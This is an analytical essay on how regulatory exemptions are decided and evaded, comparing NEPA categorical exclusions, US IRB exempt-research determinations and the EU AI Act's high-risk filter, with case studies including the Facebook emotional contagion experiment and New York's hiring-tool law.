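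Suppose the law had an override modelled on the council's guidance and listed judgements about applicants as an extraordinary circumstance. The welfare agency would have to consider whether the labels were likely to cause significant harm. If the system labelled 5% of claims, 500 applicants a month might wait an extra six weeks while officials checked their claims. The agency could decide that this delay wasn't significant because a person would still make every decision, although some applicants might be unable to pay their rent while they waited.

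The agency could also change the system so that only auditors saw the labels, and only after it had paid the claims. This would remove most of the harm from delays. A discretionary override could take that reduction into account, but the profiling bar would still apply.

A discretionary override can also cover harms unrelated to profiling. Suppose the original sorter puts 2% of medical letters in the wrong folder, and some disability claims fail because officials never see the evidence. The table shows how the two designs would treat this fault and two kinds of label.

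| What the sorter does | Automatic bar on profiling | Discretionary override |
|---|---|---|
| Marks incomplete forms so that staff can return them | Doesn't apply | Probably doesn't apply |
| Labels applicants as unreliable | Applies, however little harm the labels do | Applies if the agency thinks significant harm is likely |
| Misfiles medical letters | Doesn't apply | Could apply, if someone notices the errors |

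The designs also differ in who has to notice the problem. Under the AI Act, the provider's written assessment must explain why the system doesn't profile people. A provider that adds the labels itself knows that its explanation is out of date. But if the sorter runs on a language model, the agency's staff might instruct it to mark applicants who seem unreliable, and the provider might never find out. Article 25 of the Act would then treat the agency as the provider if the instruction made the system high-risk, but the agency's staff would first have to realise that it had.

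Under NEPA, an official is supposed to check for extraordinary circumstances each time an agency uses an exclusion. Nobody could do this for 10,000 claims a month, but a regulator could require a check whenever someone updated the sorter or changed its instructions. The reviewer could easily tell whether the system now judged applicants. To find the misfiled letters, they would also have to compare a sample of the folders with the original documents.

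## Avoiding review by redefining or splitting an activity

An override works only if someone first asks whether a case is exempt. A proponent may avoid that question by describing the activity so that it falls outside the law and needs no exemption, or by segmentation, which means dividing one activity into parts that each look exempt. Either can be legitimate, since every law has a limited scope and some large projects really are collections of smaller ones.

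### The Facebook emotional contagion study

For one week in January 2012, Facebook altered the News Feeds of 689,003 users to find out whether emotions spread online. It used software to label posts positive or negative based on the emotional words they contained, then hid some positive posts from one group of users and some negative posts from another. It hid posts at random from control groups. Users who saw fewer positive posts wrote slightly gloomier updates, with about one fewer positive word per thousand.

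Adam Kramer of Facebook and two researchers who had been at Cornell University during the experiment, Jeffrey Hancock and Jamie Guillory, published the results in the journal PNAS in June 2014. Nobody had asked the users for permission, but the three researchers argued that users had given informed consent by accepting Facebook's data policy when they signed up.

Cornell's IRB didn't review the Facebook experiment, and the explanations in The Laboratorium's *Parsing The Facebook Study's Authorship and Review* (2014) don't quite agree. Cornell stated that Facebook had run the experiment independently and that Hancock had seen only results, not users' data. The board therefore concluded that he was "not directly engaged in human research". The paper's editor at PNAS, Susan Fiske, had understood from the authors that the board approved the study because it used a "pre-existing dataset". That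 is hard to reconcile with the paper, which credits all three authors with designing the research.

According to *A Framework for Navigating Institutional Review Board (IRB) Oversight*, people are "engaged" in research if they intervene or interact with subjects for research purposes, for example by manipulating their environment, or if they obtain identifiable private information about them. Facebook's staff manipulated the subjects' environment and held the data, so Cornell's conclusion was defensible. As PNAS's editor-in-chief pointed out in *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* (Verma, 2014), Facebook was a private company and had no obligation to follow the Common Rule. If Hancock had run the same experiment from Cornell, he would have needed the board's approval.

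*The Law and Ethics of Experiments on Social Media Users* (Grimmelmann, 2015) uses the term "IRB laundering" for cases where a regulated institution avoids review by leaving enough of the work to an unregulated one. Grimmelmann considers stopping this practice the most urgent reform in this area.

Facebook's experiment would not have qualified for any exemption. In 2012 no exempt category covered an experiment that changed what adults saw in their daily lives. The newer category for benign interventions wouldn't cover it either, because the users hadn't agreed in advance and the intervention lasted a week. An IRB might still have approved it, since the average effect was tiny and boards can waive consent for some minimal-risk studies. But a reviewer could have asked what the experiment might do to users with depression, or whether Facebook should leave out teenagers.

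Facebook announced changes to its research practices that October, as Meyer (2014) reported in *Facebook Announces New Research Policies*. Bit by Bit's *Emotional Contagion* relays a more pessimistic view, that companies kept running such experiments and just stopped talking about them. A stricter definition of "engaged" would stop academics from avoiding review by working with a company, but the company could still experiment alone. Many scholars surveyed in *United in Big Data* complained about this difference in treatment between academics and companies.

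Several entries on the AI Act's high-risk list cover systems used by public authorities or on their behalf, so a police force can't escape the rules by hiring a contractor. But the European Commission would not apply these entries to an accounting firm that looks for money laundering to meet its own legal duties, because the firm isn't acting for the police. A similar rule in research would probably not have covered the Facebook study, since the company said it ran the experiment for its own purposes.

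### The Michigan intensive-care checklist

The definition of "research" can also bring too much under review. In the mid-2000s Peter Pronovost, a doctor at Johns Hopkins University, worked with more than 100 intensive-care units, mostly in Michigan, to prevent bloodstream infections from catheters in large veins. Doctors followed a checklist of five standard precautions, such as washing their hands and cleaning the patient's skin with antiseptic, and the units reported their infection rates to the researchers. Within three months the median rate fell from 2.7 infections per 1,000 catheter-days to zero (a catheter-day is one patient with a catheter for one day).

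The Johns Hopkins IRB had treated the project as exempt, and nobody asked the patients for consent. After a complaint, the HHS office that enforces the Common Rule concluded in 2007 that the project was research on people and should have gone through review. The rule defines research as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalisable knowledge. The office's argument was reasonable, because Pronovost's team had introduced the checklist partly to learn whether it worked and to publish the results.

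Oddly, a hospital could still adopt the same checklist to improve care without any IRB involvement, as long as it wasn't trying to produce knowledge for others. Measuring the infections added some risk to patients' privacy but very little to their health. And delaying the checklist could harm patients. If a group of hospitals recorded 10,000 catheter-days a month at the original median rate, each month without the checklist would mean about 27 infections.

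After public criticism, including a *New York Times* article by the surgeon Atul Gawande, the office said in February 2008 that the hospitals could continue because they were now using the checklist only for patient care. It added that the original project would probably have qualified for expedited review and a waiver of consent. Requiring review looks needless here, though the burden would have been small if the board had acted quickly. Facebook's experiment escaped review because of who ran it, and the checklist project needed review because of its purpose, so officials could decide both cases without considering how dangerous either project was.

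### What counts as a major federal action

Some critics think NEPA's boundary has the same fault as the checklist case, on a much larger scale. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Categorical Exclusions Aren't Enough* (2025) argues that the law's reach had grown far beyond its original intent by 1978, when categorical exclusions appeared. NEPA covers "major" federal actions, yet agencies have exclusions for picnics and for hiring staff. On this view, an agency that writes an exclusion for picnics concedes that a picnic is a major federal action.

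The argument is persuasive for activities like picnics. The Council on Environmental Quality now lets agencies act on it by deleting an exclusion because the activity is "no longer to be considered a major Federal action". The agency has to explain its reasons, consult the council and tell the public, but the explanation can be brief. The guidance doesn't call for evidence about environmental effects, though it does for a new exclusion.

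When an agency redefines an activity as outside NEPA, it also stops checking for extraordinary circumstances. This hardly matters for a trivial activity such as a picnic, but the statute's definition of a "major federal action" depends on federal control, not on size or harm. For example, it leaves out private projects with "no or minimal" federal funding. If an agency pays $2 million towards a $100 million factory next to a wetland, an official could call 2% minimal, and the factory would then need no NEPA review unless some other federal decision, such as a permit, triggered one. Redefinition saves little time on trivial activities, because their exclusions are already quick to apply, and the most on large projects with a small federal share, where a mistake would be more serious.

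### New York City's hiring law

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use an "automated employment decision tool" to get a yearly audit for race and gender bias, publish it and notify applicants. The definition covers software that uses machine learning to produce a simplified output, such as a score or ranking. According to *Null Compliance* (2024), the employer must also use the output in one of three ways:

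- It relies on the output alone.
- It gives the output more weight than any other criterion.
- It lets the output overrule conclusions from other factors, including a person's judgement.

Two employers can therefore use the same model and have different duties. Suppose an employer gives an AI score 40% of the weight in each decision, an interview 35% and a written test 25%. The tool needs an audit because the score has the most weight. If the employer then combines the interview and the test into one "human assessment" criterion worth 60%, the score no longer has the most weight and the tool may fall outside the law, although every applicant's total stays the same.

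*Null Compliance* found that the law offers no formal way to challenge an employer's judgment about whether its tool is covered, even if a regulator might consider that judgment a sham. Only 18 of the 391 employers in the study had posted an audit, and outsiders couldn't tell how many of the others were required to.

The drafters had good reason to consider how an employer uses a tool, because a score that nobody reads can't hurt applicants. They also had to regulate employers, since many developers are outside the city's jurisdiction. But they made the law depend on weights that employers choose and can easily change. A sturdier test would be whether removing the score would change who is shortlisted. An auditor could check that by recalculating past shortlists, at least where the employer had kept the scores.

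### Safety components in the EU AI Act

AI in a regulated product can be high-risk if it is a "safety component". In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) narrowed that term. The old definition covered any component with a "safety function" without explaining what a safety function was, and legislators thought it was unclear and might make too many systems high-risk. A component now has a safety function only if its intended purpose, as determined by the provider, is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, so being part of a regulated product isn't enough.

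A lift might have three AI systems. The first stops the doors from closing on people, so it is clearly a safety component. The second sends lifts to busy floors to cut waiting times, and probably isn't one. The third predicts when parts will wear out. Its provider sells it as a way to reduce downtime, so judged by purpose alone, it is an efficiency tool. But if technicians stop inspecting the brakes because the software reports no problem, a missed fault could kill someone.

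Under Article 6(1b), the clause on dangerous failures, the predictive system is a safety component however the provider markets it. The old definition already covered dangerous failures, so the amendment is less drastic than its new wording about purpose suggests. A provider could still argue that the danger comes from the technicians' decision to skip inspections and not from the software's failure.

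The new test for safety components is harder to manipulate than New York's, because a provider can rewrite a statement of purpose far more easily than it can change what happens when a product breaks. A provider could still manipulate the new test, though, because the provider is the first to judge what would happen.

### Rules against segmentation

Suppose a rule exempts building projects under five acres from review, and a developer wants to build houses on 18 acres. The developer could apply for four projects of 4.5 acres each. Every application would be accurate and would fit the exemption.

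Under NEPA's 1978 regulations, an agency could not avoid a finding of significance for an action by "breaking it down into small component parts", and it had to study connected actions together. Actions were connected if one automatically triggered another that might need an environmental impact statement, if one could not go ahead without the other, or if both depended on a larger action for their justification. Courts often ask, similarly, whether each part has "independent utility", meaning it would be worth building by itself.

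The Forest Service wanted to build a road through a national forest in Idaho so that it could sell the timber there. It assessed the road separately from the timber sales and found no significant impact. In *Thomas v. Peterson* (1985), the Ninth Circuit ordered the agency to consider them together, because the sales required the road and were the reason for building it.

The federal rule is weaker now. With the 1978 regulations gone, it rests mainly on court decisions and on agencies' own procedures, such as the Department of the Interior's override for projects directly related to others with potentially significant effects. In 2025 the Supreme Court also ruled, in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, that an agency reviewing a Utah railway didn't have to study the oil drilling and refining that the railway might encourage. The court told judges to defer to agencies about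 where a project ends. The ruling doesn't permit an agency to split one project, since the drilling and refining were separate projects, but it makes a narrow boundary easier to defend.

California has a broader rule. Its guidelines define a project as "the whole of an action", and its courts call breaches "piecemealing". In *Laurel Heights Improvement Association v. Regents* (1988), the University of California had studied the effects of moving laboratories into part of a San Francisco building, although it expected to take over the rest later. The state's Supreme Court held that a review must cover a future expansion if it is a reasonably foreseeable consequence of the project and is likely to change the project's scope or environmental effects.

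The two approaches could give different answers for the 18 acres. Each group of houses would be useful without the others, so the developer would have a fair argument for separate reviews under the independent utility test. Under the California test, a plan showing all four phases would probably be enough to require a single review. If the developer didn't yet own the land for the last two phases, those phases might be too speculative to review usefully. California's separate exception for successive projects in the same place could still apply when the developer sought approval for them.

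### Covering one action with several exclusions

Combining exclusions resembles segmentation but can be legitimate. When no single exclusion covers a project but each part fits one, the Council on Environmental Quality's 2026 guidance allows an agency to combine exclusions if its own procedures provide for this. The guidance gives the example of approving a project under one exclusion and acquiring the land for it under another.

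The council expects the combined exclusions to support the conclusion that the project, "considered in its entirety", isn't likely to have a reasonably foreseeable significant adverse effect. The agency should record all the exclusions, and its check for extraordinary circumstances, in a single determination. Combining exclusions in this way differs from segmentation because someone has to look at the whole project before any part goes ahead.

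This condition matters because the evidence for each exclusion covers only one kind of activity. Suppose 5% of the actions under each exclusion have significant effects, and the effects are independent. A project that uses three exclusions then has a 14% chance of at least one significant effect (1 − 0.95³), and a project that uses ten has a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰). A category with a 40% rate of significant effects would be hard to justify under the council's "considerably more often than not" standard.

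The calculation leaves out effects that only the combination produces. A new car park and a new drain might each be harmless, but together they could send oily water into a stream. An official who only checks each part against the list of exclusions would miss this. Under the guidance, the record should be concise, so it may be hard to tell afterwards whether anyone considered the whole project or only wrote that they had.

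### AI systems made of several parts

Software is much easier to divide than land. A provider can quickly split one program into four services, sell them under different names and claim the Article 6(3) filter for three of them.

Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, AI systems that form part of a larger one count as a single system if their combined purpose or joint outputs materially influence a decision about an individual. A module that would be exempt alone then loses its exemption. The draft applies this rule to "split architectures" and to agentic AI systems, which carry out linked series of actions, if those actions together serve an intended high-risk purpose.

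An exception covers procedural or preparatory functions that are "genuinely separable" from the high-risk system and do not "structure or feed outputs" that materially influence how someone examines an individual case. In recruitment, a tool that schedules interviews should meet both conditions. It connects to the rest of the hiring software, but it only matches calendars and sends reminders, and nothing it produces affects who gets an interview.

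The exception is narrower than it looks. Elsewhere the draft describes preparatory tasks as ones that add structure to the inputs for a later assessment. If an AI system then carries out that assessment, the preparation will usually affect its output. Preparatory tools would therefore keep their exemption mostly when they prepare material for people. This policy is coherent, since a person may notice a garbled document that a ranking model might not detect, but the final version should state it openly.

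The rule is also stricter than a test of independent utility. A document converter has independent utility, since many offices buy one on its own, but under the draft it still becomes part of a high-risk system if that system uses its output.

Agents are a harder case because there may be no one who designed the combination. Suppose a recruiter gives a general-purpose agent access to a folder of CVs and an email account, and tells it to invite the ten best applicants. The agent has no ranking module, but it has to rank the applicants to follow the instruction. The test in the draft is the purpose for which someone intended or configured the components. This works well for a product that a provider assembled in advance, but less well when a user creates the purpose with a single sentence.

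### A hiring pipeline

Suppose a company sells recruitment software with four AI modules. The first puts CVs into a standard format, the second removes duplicates, the third extracts each applicant's skills, and the fourth ranks the applicants for a job. The table applies the draft guidelines to each module alone and then to the complete product.

| Module | If sold alone | In the complete product |
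|---|---|---|
| Reformats CVs | Exempt, because it changes only the format | High-risk, because the ranking uses its output |
| Removes duplicates | Exempt, because this is a narrow procedural task | High-risk, because it determines which files the ranking includes |
| Extracts skills | Exempt if it copies what applicants wrote, but high-risk if it judges them | High-risk |
| Ranks candidates | High-risk, because it evaluates people | High-risk |

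The skills module is the difficult one to classify, because the European Commission would exempt a tool that organises the information in CVs or sorts degrees into standard categories, but not one that produces "competence profiles" that affect shortlisting. Copying "Spanish, fluent" into a database field would be exempt. Inferring leadership potential from someone's job history is an evaluation, and almost certainly also profiling, which would by itself rule out the exemption.

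An example shows why the modules should be reviewed together. Suppose 1,000 people apply and the software shortlists 50. The reformatting module drops the right-hand column of two-column CVs, where 80 applicants have listed their skills. The skills module finds no skills for them, and the ranking module puts them near the bottom. If those 80 were as good as everyone else, about four of them should have been shortlisted. Someone who tested only the ranking module would find that it worked correctly on the data it received.

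If the four modules are one high-risk system, the provider's testing and risk management must also cover the reformatting. The added burden is moderate if another firm supplies the reformatting module, because the EU's amended AI Act requires the supplier to agree in writing to give the provider the information and technical access it needs. Most tools that are public under an open-source licence are exempt from this requirement.

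The position is less clear if an employer buys the modules from four companies and connects them itself. The combination is just as risky, but the draft's passage on combined systems doesn't specify who counts as the provider. If the employer has turned an exempt tool into part of a high-risk system, it may become the provider under Article 25, and the tool's original provider would normally have to help the employer comply. The original provider can avoid this duty by clearly specifying that nobody may change the tool into a high-risk system. Suppliers of simple modules have a strong incentive to include that restriction in their terms, which would leave the employer responsible for software it can't inspect.

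The company could also drop the ranking module and let recruiters search the extracted skills. The remaining modules would then probably be exempt. But the fault with two-column CVs would remain. A recruiter who searched for "Spanish" would not see the 80 applicants whose skills had disappeared, and would have no sign that anyone was missing.

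## Who decides whether a case is exempt

Someone has to check whether each new case fits the exempt category and whether any override applies. A researcher planning a survey could do this in ten minutes, but wants the survey to start and so may be biased towards finding it exempt. An official at a regulator gains nothing from the survey, but has never heard of it and may have 400 other files to read.

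The table compares five ways of assigning the decision. The times are examples, and the other entries are judgements.

| Who decides | Speed | Cost | Conflict of interest | Knowledge of the case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The proponent alone | Immediate | Almost nothing | Severe | Best on the facts, often poor on the rules |
| The proponent with a fixed checklist | Under 15 minutes in a US pilot | Low, once someone has written and tested the checklist | Severe, but harder to act on without lying | Good on the facts, and the checklist supplies the rules |
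| A colleague or office in the same institution | About 8 days at the University of Michigan | Staff time | Moderate | Good, if the proponent describes the case fully |
| An outside reviewer | Depends on the contract | A fee, usually at the proponent's expense | Moderate, because the reviewer wants repeat business | Limited to the documents |
| The regulator | Up to three months in a 2023 EU proposal | Public money, plus the proponent's delay | Low | Weak on the facts, strong on the rules |

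Under NEPA, the federal agency decides whether a project is exempt. An agency that wants to thin a forest it manages judges its own project, although the official who signs the decision may not be the one who planned the work. When a company asks to build a pipeline on federal land, the same agency is more independent of the applicant and acts more like a regulator.

American universities vary more, because the Common Rule lets each institution choose who decides. Georgetown University's *Exempt Research* reserves the decision for IRB personnel. The University of Virginia tells investigators that they cannot "self-exempt". Experienced IRB staff decide instead, and they must explain a refusal in writing and let the investigator respond. At the University of Oregon, investigators assess their own studies first, but the *Exempt Self Assessment Tool Instructions* forbids them to begin the research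 until the compliance office confirms the result.

An outside reviewer may still have an interest in the outcome. The genetic testing company 23andMe submitted a study of its customers to a scientific journal with no evidence that an IRB had seen it. After the first round of journal review, the company produced a report from a commercial firm, which had concluded that the work was "not human subjects research" because the researchers never interacted with the customers and couldn't readily identify them. In *Consent and Internet-Enabled Human Genomics*, the journal's editors called this "preposterous" on its face, but conceded that it followed federal guidance and common practice.

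A university's own board might well have agreed with the firm. The timing is more troubling because the company had already finished the study and needed a favourable answer to publish it. Any reviewer who depends on fees from proponents has some reason to give them favourable answers.

Regulators rarely decide in advance whether an individual study is exempt, but they can overrule those who do. HHS has the final say on studies it conducts or funds. Since the 2018 revision, according to HHS, federal department heads must use this power consistently with the Belmont Report, a 1979 statement of ethical principles for research.

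### OHRP's advice on self-determination

The Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP) is the part of HHS that enforces the Common Rule. It allows universities to let investigators decide whether their own studies are exempt, but advises against it. In an archived copy from 2011, OHRP already described this advice as "long-standing".

In its guidance on the HHS website, OHRP gives two reasons against leaving the decision to investigators alone. They have a conflict of interest, and they often lack detailed knowledge of the regulations. A university that left it to them would "likely risk inaccurate determinations".

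OHRP does accept self-determination with safeguards. A university can write a checklist of yes-or-no questions for certain categories, so that particular answers clearly establish that a study is exempt. The investigator files the completed checklist and can start work immediately, before anyone else reads it. OHRP judges the procedure mainly by whether it leads to correct results. It doesn't specify an acceptable error rate, though, and a university that never reviews its completed checklists can't know its own error rate.

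Fixed questions help with both of OHRP's worries. An investigator who decides alone whether an experiment is "benign" can give a generous answer in good faith. But if the investigator answers "no" to "Will you recruit anyone under 18?" and then surveys a secondary school, someone can later prove that the answer was a lie or an obvious mistake. This works only for questions of fact. If the question on the form is "Is the intervention benign?", the judgement is still left to the investigator.

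### Two universities that allow it

The University of California, Irvine has used a self-determination tool since April 2018, having announced it the month before in UC Irvine's *Streamlining IRB Exempt Research Review* (2018). UC Irvine's *IRB Review of Human Subjects Research* (2022) limits the tool to categories 1 to 4, which include surveys, benign interventions and the reuse of data. It also excludes many studies within those categories, such as:

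- studies that target children, prisoners, undocumented people or adults who may be unable to consent
- studies that use the university's protected health information
- international research
- studies in which a team member has a financial interest that the university requires staff to disclose

For studies that remain eligible, Irvine has gone further than OHRP's example. The IRB has delegated the decision to faculty researchers, and UC Irvine's *The Exempt Self-Determination Process at UCI* (2025) states that IRB review "is not required and will not be provided". If a researcher sends the IRB an eligible study anyway, the staff return it. The researcher must register the decision in the university's system, but gets no confirmation. If a sponsor asks, the university will say that the result counts as an official IRB confirmation of exemption.

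The policy prevents cautious researchers from filling the IRB's queue with easy cases. It also removes a second opinion for researchers who are unsure, although staff will still answer questions. The bar on financial interests covers only part of the conflict that worries OHRP, since a doctoral student with no money at stake may still be eager to finish on time.

Iowa State University started a similar system in September 2024 but restricts it more. The investigator completes a form with closed questions, the department chair also signs it, and the software certifies the exemption by email. The university's *IRB Exempt Review Wizard* (2024) excludes research that involves vulnerable groups, any conflict of interest or any external funding.

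The funding restriction matters because the Common Rule binds research that federal departments conduct or support. By excluding funded studies, Iowa State mostly limits its software to studies that the rule doesn't legally cover. A mistake in one of these studies may hurt a participant but is unlikely to put the university in breach of federal rules.

Iowa State also tests the software's answers. The investigator must write an ordinary description of the study within 30 days of submitting the form, and the software withholds the certificate until the description arrives. IRB staff compare the description with the form and revoke the certificate if the two conflict. An investigator who ticked "no" for vulnerable groups but described interviews with the lab's own students would probably fail this check, because the form treats subordinates as vulnerable. The university plans to reduce or end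 the comparison once it is satisfied that the form works. This is a sensible way to meet OHRP's condition, because the university collects evidence about accuracy before relying on the software alone.

### The decision tool proposed in 2015

Federal officials once planned to give every university a checklist of this kind. In September 2015, while revising the Common Rule, they proposed that institutions could determine exemptions in only two ways. Either someone knowledgeable about the categories would decide, or the institution would use an online tool that a federal agency had built. Investigators could generally decide for themselves only if they used the tool.

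The tool would use answers to questions about a study to determine whether it was exempt. An institution that relied on the result would have a "safe harbor", meaning that regulators would accept the determination as long as the answers were accurate. Using the tool would be voluntary.

The proposal drew about 280 comments, split about evenly between support and opposition, according to the Federal Register. Supporters hoped it would shorten waits for exempt determinations. Opponents thought that investigators shouldn't judge their own research, or that they would enter misleading answers to get the result they wanted. Others replied that an investigator could already mislead an IRB on an ordinary application. Some doubted that a federal safe harbour would protect a university if a participant sued.

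A large majority of the commenters said they couldn't properly assess a tool they hadn't seen. Officials had not built one, and Julie Kaneshiro, OHRP's deputy director, explained in *Changes to Common Rule Would Change Exemptions* that they wouldn't until there was a final rule. The final rule, published in January 2017, left the tool out because it had been hard for people to comment without one.

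Officials could have avoided this circular problem by releasing even a rough prototype with the proposal. In the final rule, they wrote that a well-designed and validated tool could still be useful and promised to seek comments separately if they developed one. Because the tool failed, they also dropped a linked proposal to require institutions to document every exemption, even though that safeguard didn't depend on the tool.

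Alan Stockdale, who chairs the IRB of the Education Development Center, a non-profit in Massachusetts, was relieved. In Relias Media's *Common Rule Change Took Six Years to Complete*, he said self-determination had been "a terrible idea". The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, offers an online questionnaire, but Advarra's *NIH Decision Tool Updated to Incorporate Revised Common Rule* reports that NIH warns against relying on the result alone to decide whether a study is exempt.

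### How often investigators get it right

There is little published evidence on this question. The main study is a pilot by the Federal Demonstration Partnership, a group of 10 federal agencies and 154 institutions that tries to reduce paperwork for researchers. The pilot ran from 2014 to 2017 at 10 universities that volunteered. Investigators entered 542 studies into an automated questionnaire, called a wizard, and the universities' IRBs independently reviewed the same studies.

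The wizard's developers report in the Association for Psychological Science's *Using an Automated Wizard to Process Minimal-Risk Research* that investigators took less than 15 minutes on average. The wizard fully processed only 264 of the studies, just under half. It flagged about 30% of the studies for closer attention, for example because they involved children or an instructor's own students. It flagged another 120 because the answers suggested that the investigator had misunderstood what counts as "research" or a "human subject".

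The wizard agreed with the IRB on 81% of the 264 studies, which leaves about 50 disagreements. The developers argue that the true rate of agreement might be as high as 94%. In at least 10 of the disagreements, the university had stricter rules than the government, and in up to 23, the investigator had misunderstood the exempt categories. Subtracting all 33 leaves about 17 disagreements, or 6% of the studies.

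Only part of that adjustment is convincing. It is fair to remove the 10 cases in which a university reviewed more than the law requires, because they don't show that the wizard was wrong. But misunderstandings should still count as errors, because the question is whether investigators can apply the categories without help. Removing only the 10 cases gives an agreement rate of about 85%.

Even that figure is hard to interpret, for several reasons:

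- The summary doesn't separate wrongful exemptions from needless reviews. The developers admit that the wizard didn't screen well enough for sensitive information, such as drug use, in studies that could identify people. That fault would tend to cause wrongful exemptions.
- The IRBs' decisions aren't a perfect standard. When seven medical schools reviewed the same trial of surgery lessons, they reached three different conclusions, so two IRBs might not agree with each other much more than 85% of the time.
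- An IRB was going to review every study anyway, so investigators had little reason to shade their answers. The pilot probably tested their understanding better than their honesty.

The developers have since revised the wizard to ask the disqualifying questions first. It now handles only surveys, interviews, classroom research and the reuse of data, and it refers studies to the IRB if they collect sensitive information along with identities. These changes should reduce wrongful exemptions, but according to the summary, the comparison with human reviewers is still in progress.

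Christine DeLussey, who supervises IRB operations at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, estimates that about 10% of studies that investigators submit as exempt don't qualify. *Suggestions for Improving Exempt Determinations by IRBs* (Young, 2019) also quotes Erica Heath, a retired IRB director, who blames confusing definitions and doesn't think "people are trying to get away with things". Both were describing investigators who expect someone to check their work, and investigators might take less care if they expected no check.

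Some universities use similar checklists at an earlier step, to decide whether a hospital's quality-improvement project counts as research at all. *Self-Certification Tool Formalizes Process to Decide Between QI and Research* describes a "stunning drop" in formal submissions to an IRB after it introduced one. The drop shows that the form saved work, but not that it classified projects correctly, because a form that wrongly cleared every project would reduce submissions even more.

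The error rate alone wouldn't settle who should decide. Suppose 1,000 investigators a year claim an exemption at one university and 100 of them are wrong, the same rate as at the Philadelphia hospital. A checklist might stop 70 of the 100, and an IRB office might stop 90. If the office takes eight days to review each study, investigators wait a combined 8,000 days to prevent 20 more wrongful exemptions, or 400 days for each one. That delay looks wasteful if the 20 studies are anonymous surveys that failed to qualify on a technicality, but it is much easier to justify if a few of them record the names of people who use illegal drugs.

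### What IRBs add to exempt studies

Critics of IRBs think the eight days the office takes usually achieve very little. The wizard's developers argue that reviewing low-risk studies is slow and does little to protect anyone. Adrienne Bonilla, a research administrator at the University at Albany, describes "mission creep", in which fear of lawsuits leads institutions to review studies that the rules exempt. If something goes wrong, she says, "it will be the university in the headlines". An organisation of psychologists told federal officials that IRBs tend to exaggerate the psychological risks of research.

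Defenders of having a review office decide exemptions also value its conversations with investigators. Most of the studies that reach Stockdale's office are exempt, but he still discusses consent and research ethics with the investigators. He worries that if they had an online tool, they would "say, 'I'm exempt,' and then go away". Many commenters on the 2015 proposal also doubted that investigators could judge the risks of disclosure, since information that seems innocuous to a researcher may harm someone else.

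Reviewers can also correct the opposite mistake, in which a researcher deciding alone might apply for review that the study doesn't need. Stockdale says researchers tend to assume "educational settings" means schools, while his board might include a library.

Stockdale argues more convincingly for giving investigators advice than for making them wait for it. A university could let simple studies begin at once and still offer regular hours when investigators can ask questions, as the Philadelphia hospital does. But the investigators who most need advice may not know they need it. The critics' case is also incomplete, because nobody has a good measure of how much protection IRBs provide. *A Scoping Review of Empirical Research Relating to Quality and Effectiveness* found that researchers had done little, if anything, to validate the existing tools for assessing ethics boards.

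### How the EU settled on self-assessment

The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act treated every system on its high-risk list as high-risk, so nobody had to decide whether one was exempt. Industry groups objected that this would burden software that played only a trivial role. In December 2022, the member states' governments proposed leaving out systems whose output was "purely accessory" to a decision. The European Parliament's version of June 2023 also allowed exemptions, but it gave regulators a part in deciding which systems qualified.

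Under the Parliament's text, a provider that thought its listed system posed no significant risk had to notify the national authority and give its reasons. If the system was for use in several countries, the provider notified a new EU office instead. The authority had three months to object. The provider could start selling before then, but faced a fine if it had misclassified the system.

Industry groups generally liked the filter but not the notification, which they argued would delay harmless products and overload authorities with paperwork. They could also point out that EU law already lets manufacturers assess many ordinary products themselves.

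In September 2023, more than 100 civil society organisations, including European Digital Rights, called on lawmakers to drop the filter and return to the 2021 approach. They argued that a company shouldn't decide whether the law applies to it when it profits from the answer. They also expected companies to interpret the test differently, and authorities to lack the staff to catch abuses. The Parliament's legal service criticised a draft of the filter that autumn, partly because it left so much to providers.

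In December 2023, the negotiators agreed to replace the general question about significant risk with the four conditions of Article 6(3), and to replace the notification with a written self-assessment and an entry in an EU database. The Act's preamble doesn't explain why they dropped the notification.

These changes fit together to some extent, because a provider needs less supervision to apply a specific test than a vague one. But the four conditions are still far from the yes-or-no questions OHRP has in mind. The provider has to judge whether a task is "narrow" or "preparatory", and may save a great deal of money by answering yes. The EU gives the proponent more freedom than OHRP recommends, even though AI products may affect many more people than a typical survey does.

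A customer might in theory check whether a system is really exempt. The European Commission encourages organisations that buy a system to look up its exemption in the database. The customer knows how it will use the system, which the provider may not. But under the Act, an exemption also spares the customer the duties that come with using a high-risk system, so a customer who doubts the exemption has little reason to complain.

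The industry's objection about paperwork depends on how closely authorities would have read the notifications. If providers sent 10,000 a year across the EU and an official spent half a day on each, the work would require about 23 full-time staff. At two weeks each, it would require about 450. Half a day is probably enough to notice that a supposedly exempt product ranks job applicants, but not to test whether the product does something the provider left out of the notification.

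Under the Parliament's plan, the authority had to reply only if it thought the system was misclassified. An overworked authority would often have stayed silent, and providers could have presented that silence to customers as approval.

As a compromise, the EU could adapt the American wizard and ask every provider a few factual questions, such as whether the system gives any person a score, rank or label, and whether it suggests a decision. A provider that answered "no" to all of them could register and start selling. One that answered "yes" to any question but still claimed the exemption would have to notify the authority before selling. Officials would read only the doubtful cases, and a provider with such a case could avoid them only by making a false statement in writing.

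### Software that sorts cases

Software could take over some of this work, but most official tools so far help people find or record an exemption rather than decide whether a case qualifies. In June 2025, the Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ) released the Categorical Exclusion Explorer, a searchable public database of federal agencies' exclusions. Developers can also download the data to build their own tools (CEQ, 2025).

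A road engineer can use the Explorer to check whether any agency has an exclusion for replacing culverts, but it doesn't assess the engineer's particular culvert. The consultancy ESA notes that the Explorer is limited in finding a suitable exclusion for a specific case, and the Environmental Policy Innovation Center's *A Look At CEQ's New CE Explorer* warns that the Explorer's data may not match the current official text.

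A second tool, CE Works, covers more of the process. Staff use it to select an exclusion, consult agency experts, send the decision to a superior for approval and produce a record for publication. CEQ launched a pilot in January with the Bureau of Land Management's field office in Moab, Utah (CEQ, 2026). People still make the decision, and the software mainly helps them pass it along faster. CEQ doesn't give an accuracy figure in either of its announcements.

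The government wants more automation than this. CEQ's May 2025 technology plan set minimum standards for agencies' systems, including automated project screening, according to Construction Dive. Language models are obvious candidates for this screening because they can read both project descriptions and forms.

*Benchmarking LLMs for Environmental Review and Permitting* (2024) tests how well language models answer questions about environmental impact statements. Those documents describe projects that had already gone to full review, so a high score would show that a model understands long environmental reports, but not that it can tell which projects need full review. A better test would give the model short descriptions of new projects, including some that look routine but are next to a wetland, and compare its choices with those of several experienced officials.

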